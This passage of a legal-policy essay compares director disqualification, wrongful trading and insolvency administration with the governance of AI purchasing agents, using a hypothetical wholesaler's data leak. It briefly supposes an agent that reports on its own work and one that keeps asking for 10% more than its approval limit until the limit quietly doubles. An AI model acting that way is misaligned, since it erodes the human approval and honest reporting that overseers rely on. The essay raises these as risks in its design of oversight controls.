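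A separate claim for breach of directors' duties produced a far larger sum. The second judgment, *Anthony John Wright and Geoffrey Paul Rowley v Dominic Joseph Andrew Chappell* (2024), repeats the judge's finding that by 23 June 2015 the directors should have known that insolvency was probable. BHS still took an expensive loan, and the board did not consider the creditors. Chappell's main purpose was to get a £2 million arrangement fee for himself and a secret £300,000 commission for Henningson. Without the breaches, BHS would have gone into administration at once.

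The judge therefore measured the loss by the growth in BHS's shortfall since June, leaving out the increase in the pension deficit because the directors' breaches had not caused it. Gatehouse Chambers' *BHS directors liable for trading misfeasance* (2024) gives the award as £110,230,000. Henningson and Chappell are each liable for the full amount; Chandler had settled. Moving the date back eleven weeks, from September to June, was a large part of why the award rose from £6.5 million to £110 million.

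Wilberforce Chambers, whose barristers acted for Henningson, objects that liquidators can now avoid the strict test in section 214 by showing only that insolvency was probable, and still recover much the same money as if it had been inevitable. The objection has some force, because Parliament chose the stricter test. But the directors might have escaped liability if they had considered the creditors' interests and decided in good faith to take the loan, provided that an intelligent director could have reached the same view. Because they had not considered the creditors at all, the judge asked what a reasonable director would have done. Gatehouse Chambers thought an appeal possible, but no appeal court seems to have ruled on the judgments.

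The judge also refused to reduce the awards to match the directors' £20 million of insurance, because that would reward directors for buying too little cover. Even so, nobody can expect two individuals to pay £110 million.

### Keeping people out

Banning someone from management requires less proof than making them pay damages. A liquidator seeking damages has to link a director's conduct to a measured loss, while the rules in the table mostly concern whether the person should be trusted with another company.

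| Rule | What triggers it | How long it lasts | How the person can return earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK disqualification | Conduct that shows a director of an insolvent company to be unfit | 2 to 15 years | With a court's permission |
| UK ban on reusing a name | Serving as a director in the 12 months before insolvent liquidation | 5 years | With a court's permission, or under set exceptions |
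| Irish restriction | Serving as a director of an insolvent company, unless the director acted honestly and responsibly | 5 years | By joining a company with enough paid-up capital |
| Australian ban | At least two failed companies in seven years, if the regulator finds a ban justified | Up to 5 years | With permission for a particular company |

Under section 6 of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a British court must disqualify a director of an insolvent company if it finds the director unfit. According to Cripps' *Director disqualification*, the ban is usually two to five years in less serious cases and 11 to 15 in the worst. An ordinary business mistake does not make a director unfit, but serious incompetence can.

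The collapse of Barings, a British bank, is the closest precedent for managers who gave an AI system too much authority. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million, and the bank failed in 1995. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he could hide his losses. He reported large profits, and his managers did not find out how he made them. The High Court disqualified three of them for between four and six years for incompetence, without finding any of them dishonest. A wholesaler's managers would be in much the same position if their AI purchasing agent both placed orders and wrote the reports on how they went.

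The subsidiary's directors would be in real danger if they had removed the approval step without asking for the refused orders, or had let the agent report on itself. They would have a good defence if they had raised its limit in small steps and kept an independent count of its errors, even if the leak had been just as large.

Since 2015, British courts have been able to make a disqualified director compensate creditors. The Insolvency Service's *Director disqualification* guidance says the director's conduct must have caused a quantifiable loss, and that an order is possible even if the company was dissolved without formal insolvency proceedings. The court can direct the compensation to particular creditors, so it could go directly to shoppers who lost money. Any contribution a director makes for wrongful trading goes into a common pool for creditors instead.

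The first compensation order against a disqualified director required him to repay £559,484 that he had misappropriated, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First compensation order made against disqualified director* (2020). These orders aren't limited to fraud. Herbert Smith Freehills (2023) describes a claim for £81,405 in deposits that a company's customers had lost. But only the government can apply for an order, and Macfarlanes' *Court imposes compensation order on disqualified director* counted just two claims in the scheme's early years.

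Suspending an AI system is easier to justify than banning a director, because a mistaken suspension only means a few weeks of extra approvals for the wholesaler, while a mistaken five-year ban can end an honest director's career. A court should therefore want good evidence of unfitness before it bans someone. But if agents at 10,000 deployers share the same flaw, suspending only the one that leaked barely reduces the risk.

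These rules also depend largely on insolvency, which a rich developer can avoid by paying its victims. If an agent caused €5 million of harm, a start-up's founders might face disqualification while the executives of a large AI company faced nothing under section 6. British law allows some other disqualifications in the public interest, and an Australian court banned Star's former executives for breach of duty without an insolvency. For AI, a serious failure is a better trigger for disqualification than insolvency.

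### Coming back with more at stake

Under section 819 of Ireland's Companies Act 2014, a court must restrict a director of an insolvent company for five years unless the director shows that he acted honestly and responsibly, that he cooperated with the liquidator, and that there is no other reason to restrict him. The rule also covers people who left the board in the 12 months before the winding up, according to legalguide.ie's *Restriction of Directors*.

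A restricted director can still run a company if it has enough share capital, paid in cash. The minimum is €500,000 for a public limited company and €100,000 for most others. This gives creditors a little more protection, and investors who put in €100,000 will probably ask what happened to the director's last company.

The rule would suit people who had trusted an AI system too readily, because they could try again with somebody else's money at risk and somebody else watching. But the Irish sum doesn't vary with the danger. Capital of €100,000 would cover 2% of another €5 million leak, and the new company could lose it in ordinary trading before any leak happened. For a company that runs AI agents, the sum should vary with the agents' access, as a bond would.

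An AI system can return on similar terms. After a serious failure, the deployer could restore a repaired agent's old limit only once it had passed tests for the known fault, and the provider could put down a deposit in case the failure recurred. The risk of losing the deposit would not deter the model itself, but retraining can change its behaviour directly, which the law cannot do with a director.

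Conditions on a disqualified director's return work only if the director tells the truth. In *Wilson v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, a disqualified director asked an English court for permission to run particular companies and to use a restricted name. According to LexisNexis' *CDDA s 17 and IA s 216 permission refused* (2025), the court refused because he had not been open, the companies owed tax and he had broken the terms of his interim permission. A regulator could apply the same test to a developer that wanted to resume risky work after an incident. Before resuming, OpenAI would have had to explain why it had made so few of its incidents public. Currently, a developer that pauses a training run decides for itself when to restart.

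Under section 206F of Australia's Corporations Act, the corporate regulator, ASIC, can disqualify a person from managing companies for up to five years without going to court. The person must have been an officer of at least two companies that liquidators wound up within seven years and reported as unable to pay their debts. ASIC must give the person a chance to be heard and be satisfied that a ban is justified.

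That second stage is necessary because two failures can be bad luck. If a fifth of well-run start-ups fail in this way, a competent director who served on the boards of five over seven years would have a 26% chance of at least two failures.

A raw count works even worse for software. An excellent agent that makes one serious error in 10,000 orders would make about 100 in a million, so two errors would be no reason to ban it. A regulator would need to know the number of orders as well as errors, and would have to check whether the same kind of error had returned after a supposed repair. The Australian approach applies better to the people in charge. If a manager has overseen two agents that both failed after he removed the human check, somebody should ask him to explain before he removes the check on a third agent.

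### Old businesses under new names

Sections 216 and 217 of the Insolvency Act deal with directors who let a company fail with its debts unpaid and carry on the same business through a new company, often with nearly the same name. For five years, anyone who was a director in the last 12 months before an insolvent liquidation may not manage a business that uses the old company's name, or one similar enough to suggest a connection. Anyone who breaks the rule commits a crime and becomes personally liable for debts the new company runs up while they manage it. The exceptions include buying the old business from the liquidator and giving creditors proper notice.

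The rule applies to the subsidiary's directors even if they did nothing careless, because nobody has to prove that they caused the failure. If the subsidiary was called BuyRight Agents, they could not open BuyRight AI the next month unless they had permission or an exception applied, but they could open Larkspur Systems with the same staff and software, because the rule only restricts names.

A director who has stripped a company of its assets wants to keep its name because customers trust it, but the developer of a notorious model usually has good reason to drop the name. Developers already rename their models several times a year. A ban on reusing names would therefore help a developer hide a bad record. A better rule would require a provider selling an agent to disclose which earlier models the agent came from, what serious failures they had and which tests the agent had passed. Two agents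 with different names may run on the same model, so the record should cover the model and the software around it as well as the brand.

A disqualified director is listed on a public register, which warns others and may shame the director. A similar entry for an AI model would still warn the next deployer, although it cannot shame the model. The entry might also embarrass the developer, which has other products to sell.

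### Whether bans change behaviour

There is little direct evidence that bans deter other directors, partly because nobody can count the failures they prevented. The Insolvency Service obtains roughly 1,200 disqualifications a year, and about 25,000 companies a year have recently become insolvent in England and Wales. That is about five bans for every 100 insolvent companies, although most failures involve no misconduct and some lead to bans for several directors. Damages are also uncertain. Davis, in *Learning from the mistakes of others*, compares section 214, which covers wrongful trading, to a "nudge" and describes two claims that recovered nothing.

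Bans are likely to be an especially weak deterrent against rare disasters. Suppose removing the approval step earns a director a €10,000 bonus each year and adds one percentage point to the yearly chance that the company fails. A five-year ban would cost him €400,000 in lost pay. If one failure in 20 leads to a ban, his expected cost is €200 a year. Even if every failure led to a ban, the expected cost would be €4,000 a year, and he would still gain by removing the step. Taking back the bonus if the company failed would cost him only €100 a year on average, so the company would do better not to pay a bonus for removing the step.

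The stronger reason for a ban is that it keeps a careless person out of management while it lasts. A ban would have helped at BHS only if somebody had banned Chappell before he took over the chain, which had thousands of employees. English law stops bankrupts from acting as directors, but usually for only a year, so his three earlier bankruptcies did not prevent the takeover.

Harsh sanctions could also make honest managers too cautious. Directors might close companies that they could have saved, and managers might refuse to use an AI agent that makes fewer mistakes than their staff. Wei Fan and Michelle White found in 2003 that American homeowners were about 35% more likely to own a business in states that fully protected their home in bankruptcy than in states that protected little of its value. Their study covered personal bankruptcy rather than director bans, but it suggests that people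 respond to the consequences of failure.

The law is usually said to protect directors who fail honestly. They can keep an insolvent company going if they reasonably see "light at the end of the tunnel", and judges warn against hindsight. In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited v Francesco Costa* (2026), the UK Supreme Court said that courts start by accepting a business judgment that the board genuinely believed in, but will not excuse plain bad faith. Gatehouse Chambers doubts that the BHS judgment will discourage directors from attempting rescues, and hopes that it will make them take advice earlier.

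I find that reply convincing for the law as written, but directors may feel less safe than it suggests, since even a successful defence can take years. The BHS trial began more than seven years after the company collapsed. A manager deciding about an AI agent needs protection he can rely on beforehand. If he follows a written rule for raising the agent's limit, reads the refused orders and suspends the agent after a serious error, the regulator should presume that he acted responsibly.

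The same standard should apply when clerks make the decisions. Suppose clerks would make 20 serious mistakes in a year's 2,000 orders and the agent 10. If the regulator investigates managers only when an AI system fails, a manager who wants to protect his career will keep the clerks, and outsiders will suffer twice as many serious mistakes.

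## Who takes control after a failure, and on what terms

While a regulator decides whether to ban the subsidiary's directors, somebody has to run what is left of the business. The directors know its suppliers and software but let the leak happen, while an outsider had no part in the failure but knows nothing about the company. American and British insolvency law start from opposite positions on who should take charge, but both set terms for giving power to an outsider.

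### Keep the old managers or bring in an outsider

Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can keep trading while it renegotiates its debts, and its managers normally stay. Section 1107 gives such a company, called a "debtor in possession", most of the powers and duties of a trustee, the outsider a court can appoint in place of the managers. The company does not have to investigate its own past conduct, as a trustee would.

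Under *11 U.S.C. § 1104*, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a court must appoint a trustee for "cause", which includes fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement by the current managers, before or after the company filed for bankruptcy. It must also do so if a trustee would serve the interests of creditors and others with a stake in the company. Such appointments are "a rarity", according to Justia's *Appointment or Election of a Case Trustee in Chapter 11*. According to the legislative notes in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, courts should consider the extra cost of a trustee. A court can instead appoint an examiner, who investigates but does not take over.

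In 1990, Judge Burton Lifland appointed a trustee to take control of Eastern Air Lines, which was in bankruptcy. According to LexPlug's summary, *In re Ionosphere Clubs, Inc*, the airline had repeatedly missed its own forecasts and had lost more than $1.2 billion since filing. Lifland might have tolerated some mismanagement before the bankruptcy, but not severe mismanagement that continued during it. Eastern stopped flying about nine months after the appointment.

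When a British company enters administration, an outsider takes control immediately. The *Insolvency Act 1986* allows only a qualified insolvency practitioner to become an administrator. The administrator must try to rescue the company unless that is impracticable or another course would be better for its creditors as a whole. The directors keep their posts but need his consent to use any power that could interfere with his, and he can dismiss them.

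Since 2020, British law has also offered a middle course, a moratorium that protects a company from most creditors for an initial 20 business days. The directors stay in charge while a licensed monitor watches them, and they need permission to sell assets outside the ordinary course of business.

### How often managers go, and whether it helps

In practice, most American chief executives lose their jobs too. *How costly is corporate bankruptcy for top executives*, a preliminary working paper by Eckbo, Thorburn and Wang (2011), followed 342 large public companies that filed for Chapter 11 between 1996 and 2007. Of the chief executives in post three years before the filing, 56% had gone by the end of the filing year and 81% two years after that. Even without a bankruptcy, 41% would have gone over the same five years if one in ten of those remaining had left each year.

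Eckbo and colleagues classify about half of all departures as forced. They define the category broadly, and about a quarter of the forced departures involve chief executives under 60 whose company was sold or liquidated in bankruptcy.

Creditors forced out most of the others, often through contracts. A bankrupt company usually needs a new loan to keep trading, and the lender can attach conditions. Forced departures were more likely at companies with such loans. Jiang, Li and Wang (2010) studied 474 filings from the same years and found higher chief executive turnover where hedge funds were involved.

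Lenders can also tighten control before bankruptcy. Written testimony from the Managed Funds Association (2012), which represents hedge funds, describes a study of companies that broke the terms of their loans between 1997 and 2008. Their lenders imposed stricter limits, the companies spent less on acquisitions and investment, and more chief executives left. Operating performance and market value then improved. Hedge funds benefit from strong creditor rights, and companies that are doing badly often recover somewhat without help, but the result suggests that contractual limits can work after a failure.

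There is less agreement about whether replacing the managers helps. *Postbankruptcy Performance and Management Turnover* (Hotchkiss, 1995) examined 197 public companies that had emerged from Chapter 11. More than 40% kept making operating losses in the next three years, and 32% went bankrupt again or renegotiated their debts privately. Companies did worse if their old managers had stayed involved in the restructuring. *Are CEOs to Blame for Corporate Failure* (Chowdhury and Doukas, 2021) found that companies improved after filing when a highly able chief executive stayed on.

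The two findings are compatible, since a company may benefit from keeping a good manager and from replacing a bad one. Neither study could assign managers to companies at random, so creditors may have replaced managers mainly at companies they thought were worth saving. There seems to be no comparable study of companies that replaced failed managers with an AI system.

### The terms of a newcomer's appointment

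An administrator must pass professional exams and gain experience before a professional body will license him, and the body can withdraw the licence. He also needs a bond. In Britain this is a general sum of £250,000 plus a sum for each case, based on the value of the company's assets, up to £5 million. It covers losses from his fraud or dishonesty, but not from honest mistakes. An American trustee must provide a bond within seven days of appointment, and a Justice Department official sets the amount.

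The administrator normally has eight weeks to send the creditors a plan. If they approve it, he needs their approval again for any substantial change. They can form a committee and summon him to answer questions on seven days' notice. His appointment ends after a year unless the court or the creditors extend it. The court can remove him at any time and order him to repay money he has misused or to compensate the company for breaching his duties.

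These safeguards do not always work. In *Laurence Pagden & Anor v Craig Andrew Ridgley* (Foxton, 2025), an English High Court case, the administrator had little more than two years' experience of such appointments. The trustee who held the security for a group of investors appointed him and, on the evidence, did not consult Cresta, which had invested £66 million. The trustee also agreed to pay him 5% of the first £25 million from a land sale and 15% of anything above that. Cresta objected before the sale, but the land sold for £35 million and the administrator received £2.765 million.

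The investors' new trustee asked the court to reduce the fee under the rule against excessive remuneration. Foxton held that the rule covers only fees paid from assets available to the company's creditors generally. The land was security for the investors' bonds, and their former trustee had agreed to the fee. Foxton did not decide whether the fee was too high, and other legal challenges may still be possible.

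A licence therefore did not show that the newcomer had a long record, and the person who agreed his terms did not bear the cost. The same would happen at the wholesaler if the purchasing manager who wanted the agent negotiated its contract alone. Whoever would absorb the loss, such as the finance director, should approve the terms before the agent starts.

### Ordinary business and unusual transactions

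Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, printed in GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, lets a trustee carry on a bankrupt company's ordinary business without notice or a hearing. Other uses or sales of the company's property require notice to creditors and an opportunity for a hearing, though the court does not have to hold one if nobody asks. The same rule applies to a debtor in possession.

The law firm Cole Schotz (2016) explains that courts are reluctant to interfere in routine decisions but expect a "sound business purpose" for unusual ones. vLex's *Sale, Use or Lease of Collateral* notes that the Code does not define ordinary business, so courts usually apply two tests. The horizontal test compares the transaction with what similar companies do. The vertical test considers what the company's creditors would have expected, given how it traded before. The company has to show that its transaction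 was ordinary.

The vertical test suits an AI agent well because the agent's record shows what it usually does. Other wholesalers may often order €10,000 of stock from a new supplier, but that would be unusual for an agent that has only placed small repeat orders.

The wholesaler could also treat any order larger than 95% of past orders as unusual, which would send about two orders a week for approval. But if every approved order counted towards the record, the boundary would drift upwards. If the agent kept asking for 10% more than the current boundary and the employee kept agreeing, the boundary would more than double after eight approvals, though nobody had decided to double it. The boundary should therefore change only at a formal review.

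Section 363 also restricts some transactions that would otherwise be routine. A trustee may not spend cash that secures a lender's claim without the lender's consent or the court's permission, and must keep it separate. If the company promised customers not to pass on their personal data, the trustee generally cannot break that promise by selling the data unless a consumer privacy ombudsman is appointed and the court then approves the sale. The wholesaler's agent should be under a similar restriction on sharing the delivery list, even though emailing a file costs nothing.

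American and British law differ on what happens when a newcomer exceeds these powers. An American trustee can often reverse an unauthorised transfer, so a supplier has good reason to check that the deal is ordinary. In Britain, someone who deals with an administrator in good faith and pays a fair price does not have to check whether the administrator is acting within his powers. The wholesaler's situation is closer to the British one, since a supplier that does not know about the agent's limit may still be able to hold the wholesaler to the order.

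### Separating old losses from new ones

Few suppliers would deliver to a bankrupt company on credit if they had to share its remaining money equally with everyone it already owed. The law therefore separates existing debts from the costs of running the business after the insolvency starts. Existing creditors generally have to stop suing and wait for a share, while the office-holder managing the insolvency pays the new costs first.

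In British administration, debts under contracts the administrator has made are paid before his own fees. Wages have the same priority if he keeps existing employees on, but nothing he does in his first 14 days counts as a decision to keep them. According to Guildhall Chambers, administrators have argued that redundancy and unfair dismissal payments fall outside this priority because Parliament did not list them.

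American law also gives priority to some outsiders harmed by the person who takes over a failed company. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), a fire in a bankrupt company's building spread to its neighbours' property. The Supreme Court assumed that the court-appointed receiver had been careless, and held that the neighbours' claims ranked with the costs of running the business, ahead of debts from before the bankruptcy.

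Suppose the subsidiary, now under an American trustee, still has its €500,000 and owes the shoppers €5 million. If the trustee kept the agent running and it caused €200,000 of harm to other people, those people could collect the full amount. The shoppers would then recover 6% of what they are owed instead of 10%, so they need a say in whether the agent goes back into use.

Someone who takes control after a failure does not become personally responsible for it. Under section 322 of the Bankruptcy Code, for instance, a trustee is not personally liable for penalties the company incurred. Few competent people would accept the job if they had to pay for what their predecessors had done.

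### When an AI system takes over from failed managers

Suppose the wholesaler's human purchasing team had overpaid a supplier by €200,000, and the board gave the team's work to the agent on 1 March. Although the agent would appear independent, it might repeat the team's mistakes if it used the same supplier list, prices and instructions. Somebody should record the position on that date, including open orders, disputed invoices, known errors and the files the agent can read.

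| Loss | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| €200,000 overpaid before 1 March and found in April | The old manager, and any director who failed to supervise him |
| €5,000 overpaid in the first two weeks because the agent copied an old price | The old manager, unless the new supervisor already knew the price was wrong |
| €15,000 overpaid in May because of the same price | The new supervisor, who has had time to check it |
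| €40,000 paid on a forged invoice in June | The new supervisor and whoever set the agent's limits |

The two-week allowance follows the British rule on employment contracts, though a wholesaler with thousands of prices may need longer. The allowance should not apply to dangers the supervisor can remove in an hour, such as the agent's access to the delivery list.

This division matters inside the wholesaler and between the wholesaler, its insurers and the system provider, but it does not bind outsiders. The wholesaler was the same company before and after 1 March, so a shopper with a good claim can sue it whichever manager was to blame.

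The old manager should still have to answer questions after leaving. British law requires a company's former directors to cooperate with the administrator, and the wholesaler could put a similar duty in its managers' contracts. The directors should also have to answer questions about their failure to supervise the manager, even after replacing them. Somebody independent of both teams should prepare the handover record, because the old manager has a reason to leave out errors and the new supervisor has a reason to date new errors to before the handover.

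The wholesaler could use the insolvency rules to rewrite the agent's authority. The agent could place ordinary orders without approval, up to the limit its record supports. For any unusual order or payment, it would have to notify a named supervisor and the finance director, then wait until one of them agreed in writing. It would need approval from both to use customers' personal data. Silence should not count as consent, because a creditor, whose own money is at risk, has a stronger reason to read every notice than either of them does.

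The supervisor would report to the board every month. Her appointment and the agent's authority would end after a year, or sooner if the developer withdrew the model. The board could remove her and cut off the agent's access on the same day.

She would also hold a bond for the €300,000 that the agent could commit before anyone noticed a problem. She could not fund this from her salary, so the wholesaler would pay a surety, a company that guarantees the money. If the surety charged 2% a year, the cost would be €6,000, or €3 an order at 2,000 orders a year. The bond should cover suppliers' losses whether or not anyone was dishonest. A bond like a British administrator's, which covers only fraud or dishonesty, would be of little use because the agent's most likely failure is a mistake. A surety normally recovers what it pays from the company that bought the bond, so the bond would protect suppliers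 if the wholesaler became insolvent, but the wholesaler would normally still bear the losses its agent caused.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An administrator answers to a court that does not profit from his decisions, while the wholesaler's supervisor would answer to a board that wants the agent's savings. An insurer or outside auditor would be more independent, but it could suspend the agent only if the wholesaler agreed to give it that right. Court supervision is also limited, since judges mostly deal with problems that someone brings to them. Eastern lost more than $1.2 billion under a court's supervision before it got a trustee.

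An office-holder also has a licence, a career and personal assets to lose, while an AI agent has none of these. A named supervisor fills that gap only if she has the time and authority to stop the agent. Otherwise, she becomes another person who takes the blame. People can also lose less from a failure than is assumed in law. In the study by Eckbo and colleagues, half of the incumbent chief executives kept or found full-time work, with a median change in pay close to zero. The other half lost a median of $4 million in future income.

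Close supervision is practical in insolvency because it is temporary, and the median Chapter 11 case in that study took 13 months. The wholesaler may want to use a purchasing agent for years, but the model behind it may be on sale for little more than 13 months. The wholesaler could therefore treat each model as a temporary office-holder and require a new appointment for its successor.

I think the most serious difference is that creditors know they are creditors. They can vote on the administrator's plan, form a committee and complain to the court. The shoppers on the delivery list cannot do any of this before a leak, because most of them have never heard of the wholesaler. One solution is to appoint someone to speak for people who are not there, as with the consumer privacy ombudsman in section 363.

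| Feature | What a contract can supply | What needs legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for unusual transactions | Limits in the software and in supply contracts | Limits that bind suppliers who do not know about them |
| A qualified supervisor | A named person with agreed duties and training | A licence that a professional body can withdraw |
| A bond | Payment to the people it names | A right for any outsider to claim |
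| Reporting | Reports to the board, insurer or lender | A duty to report serious failures to a regulator |
| Removal | Removal by the board, insurer or lender | A court's power to remove at an outsider's request |
| Separation of old and new losses | A division between the parties that sign | Priority for new victims over old creditors |
| Investigation of the old managers | A duty to cooperate in their contracts | Power to compel evidence from people who signed nothing |

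Britain's experience with company receivers is a reason not to rely on contracts alone. Banks used to include in their loan agreements the right to appoint an administrative receiver, who took over a failing company mainly to recover the bank's money. The Insolvency Service's *Administrative receivership* (2013) explains that Parliament barred most lenders from appointing one under security created on or after 15 September 2003, to help more companies survive. Those lenders can still appoint an administrator, who has to consider the creditors as a whole. A supervisor appointed under the wholesaler's contract with its lender or system provider would probably similarly favour whoever wrote the contract, and shoppers would have had no part in writing it.
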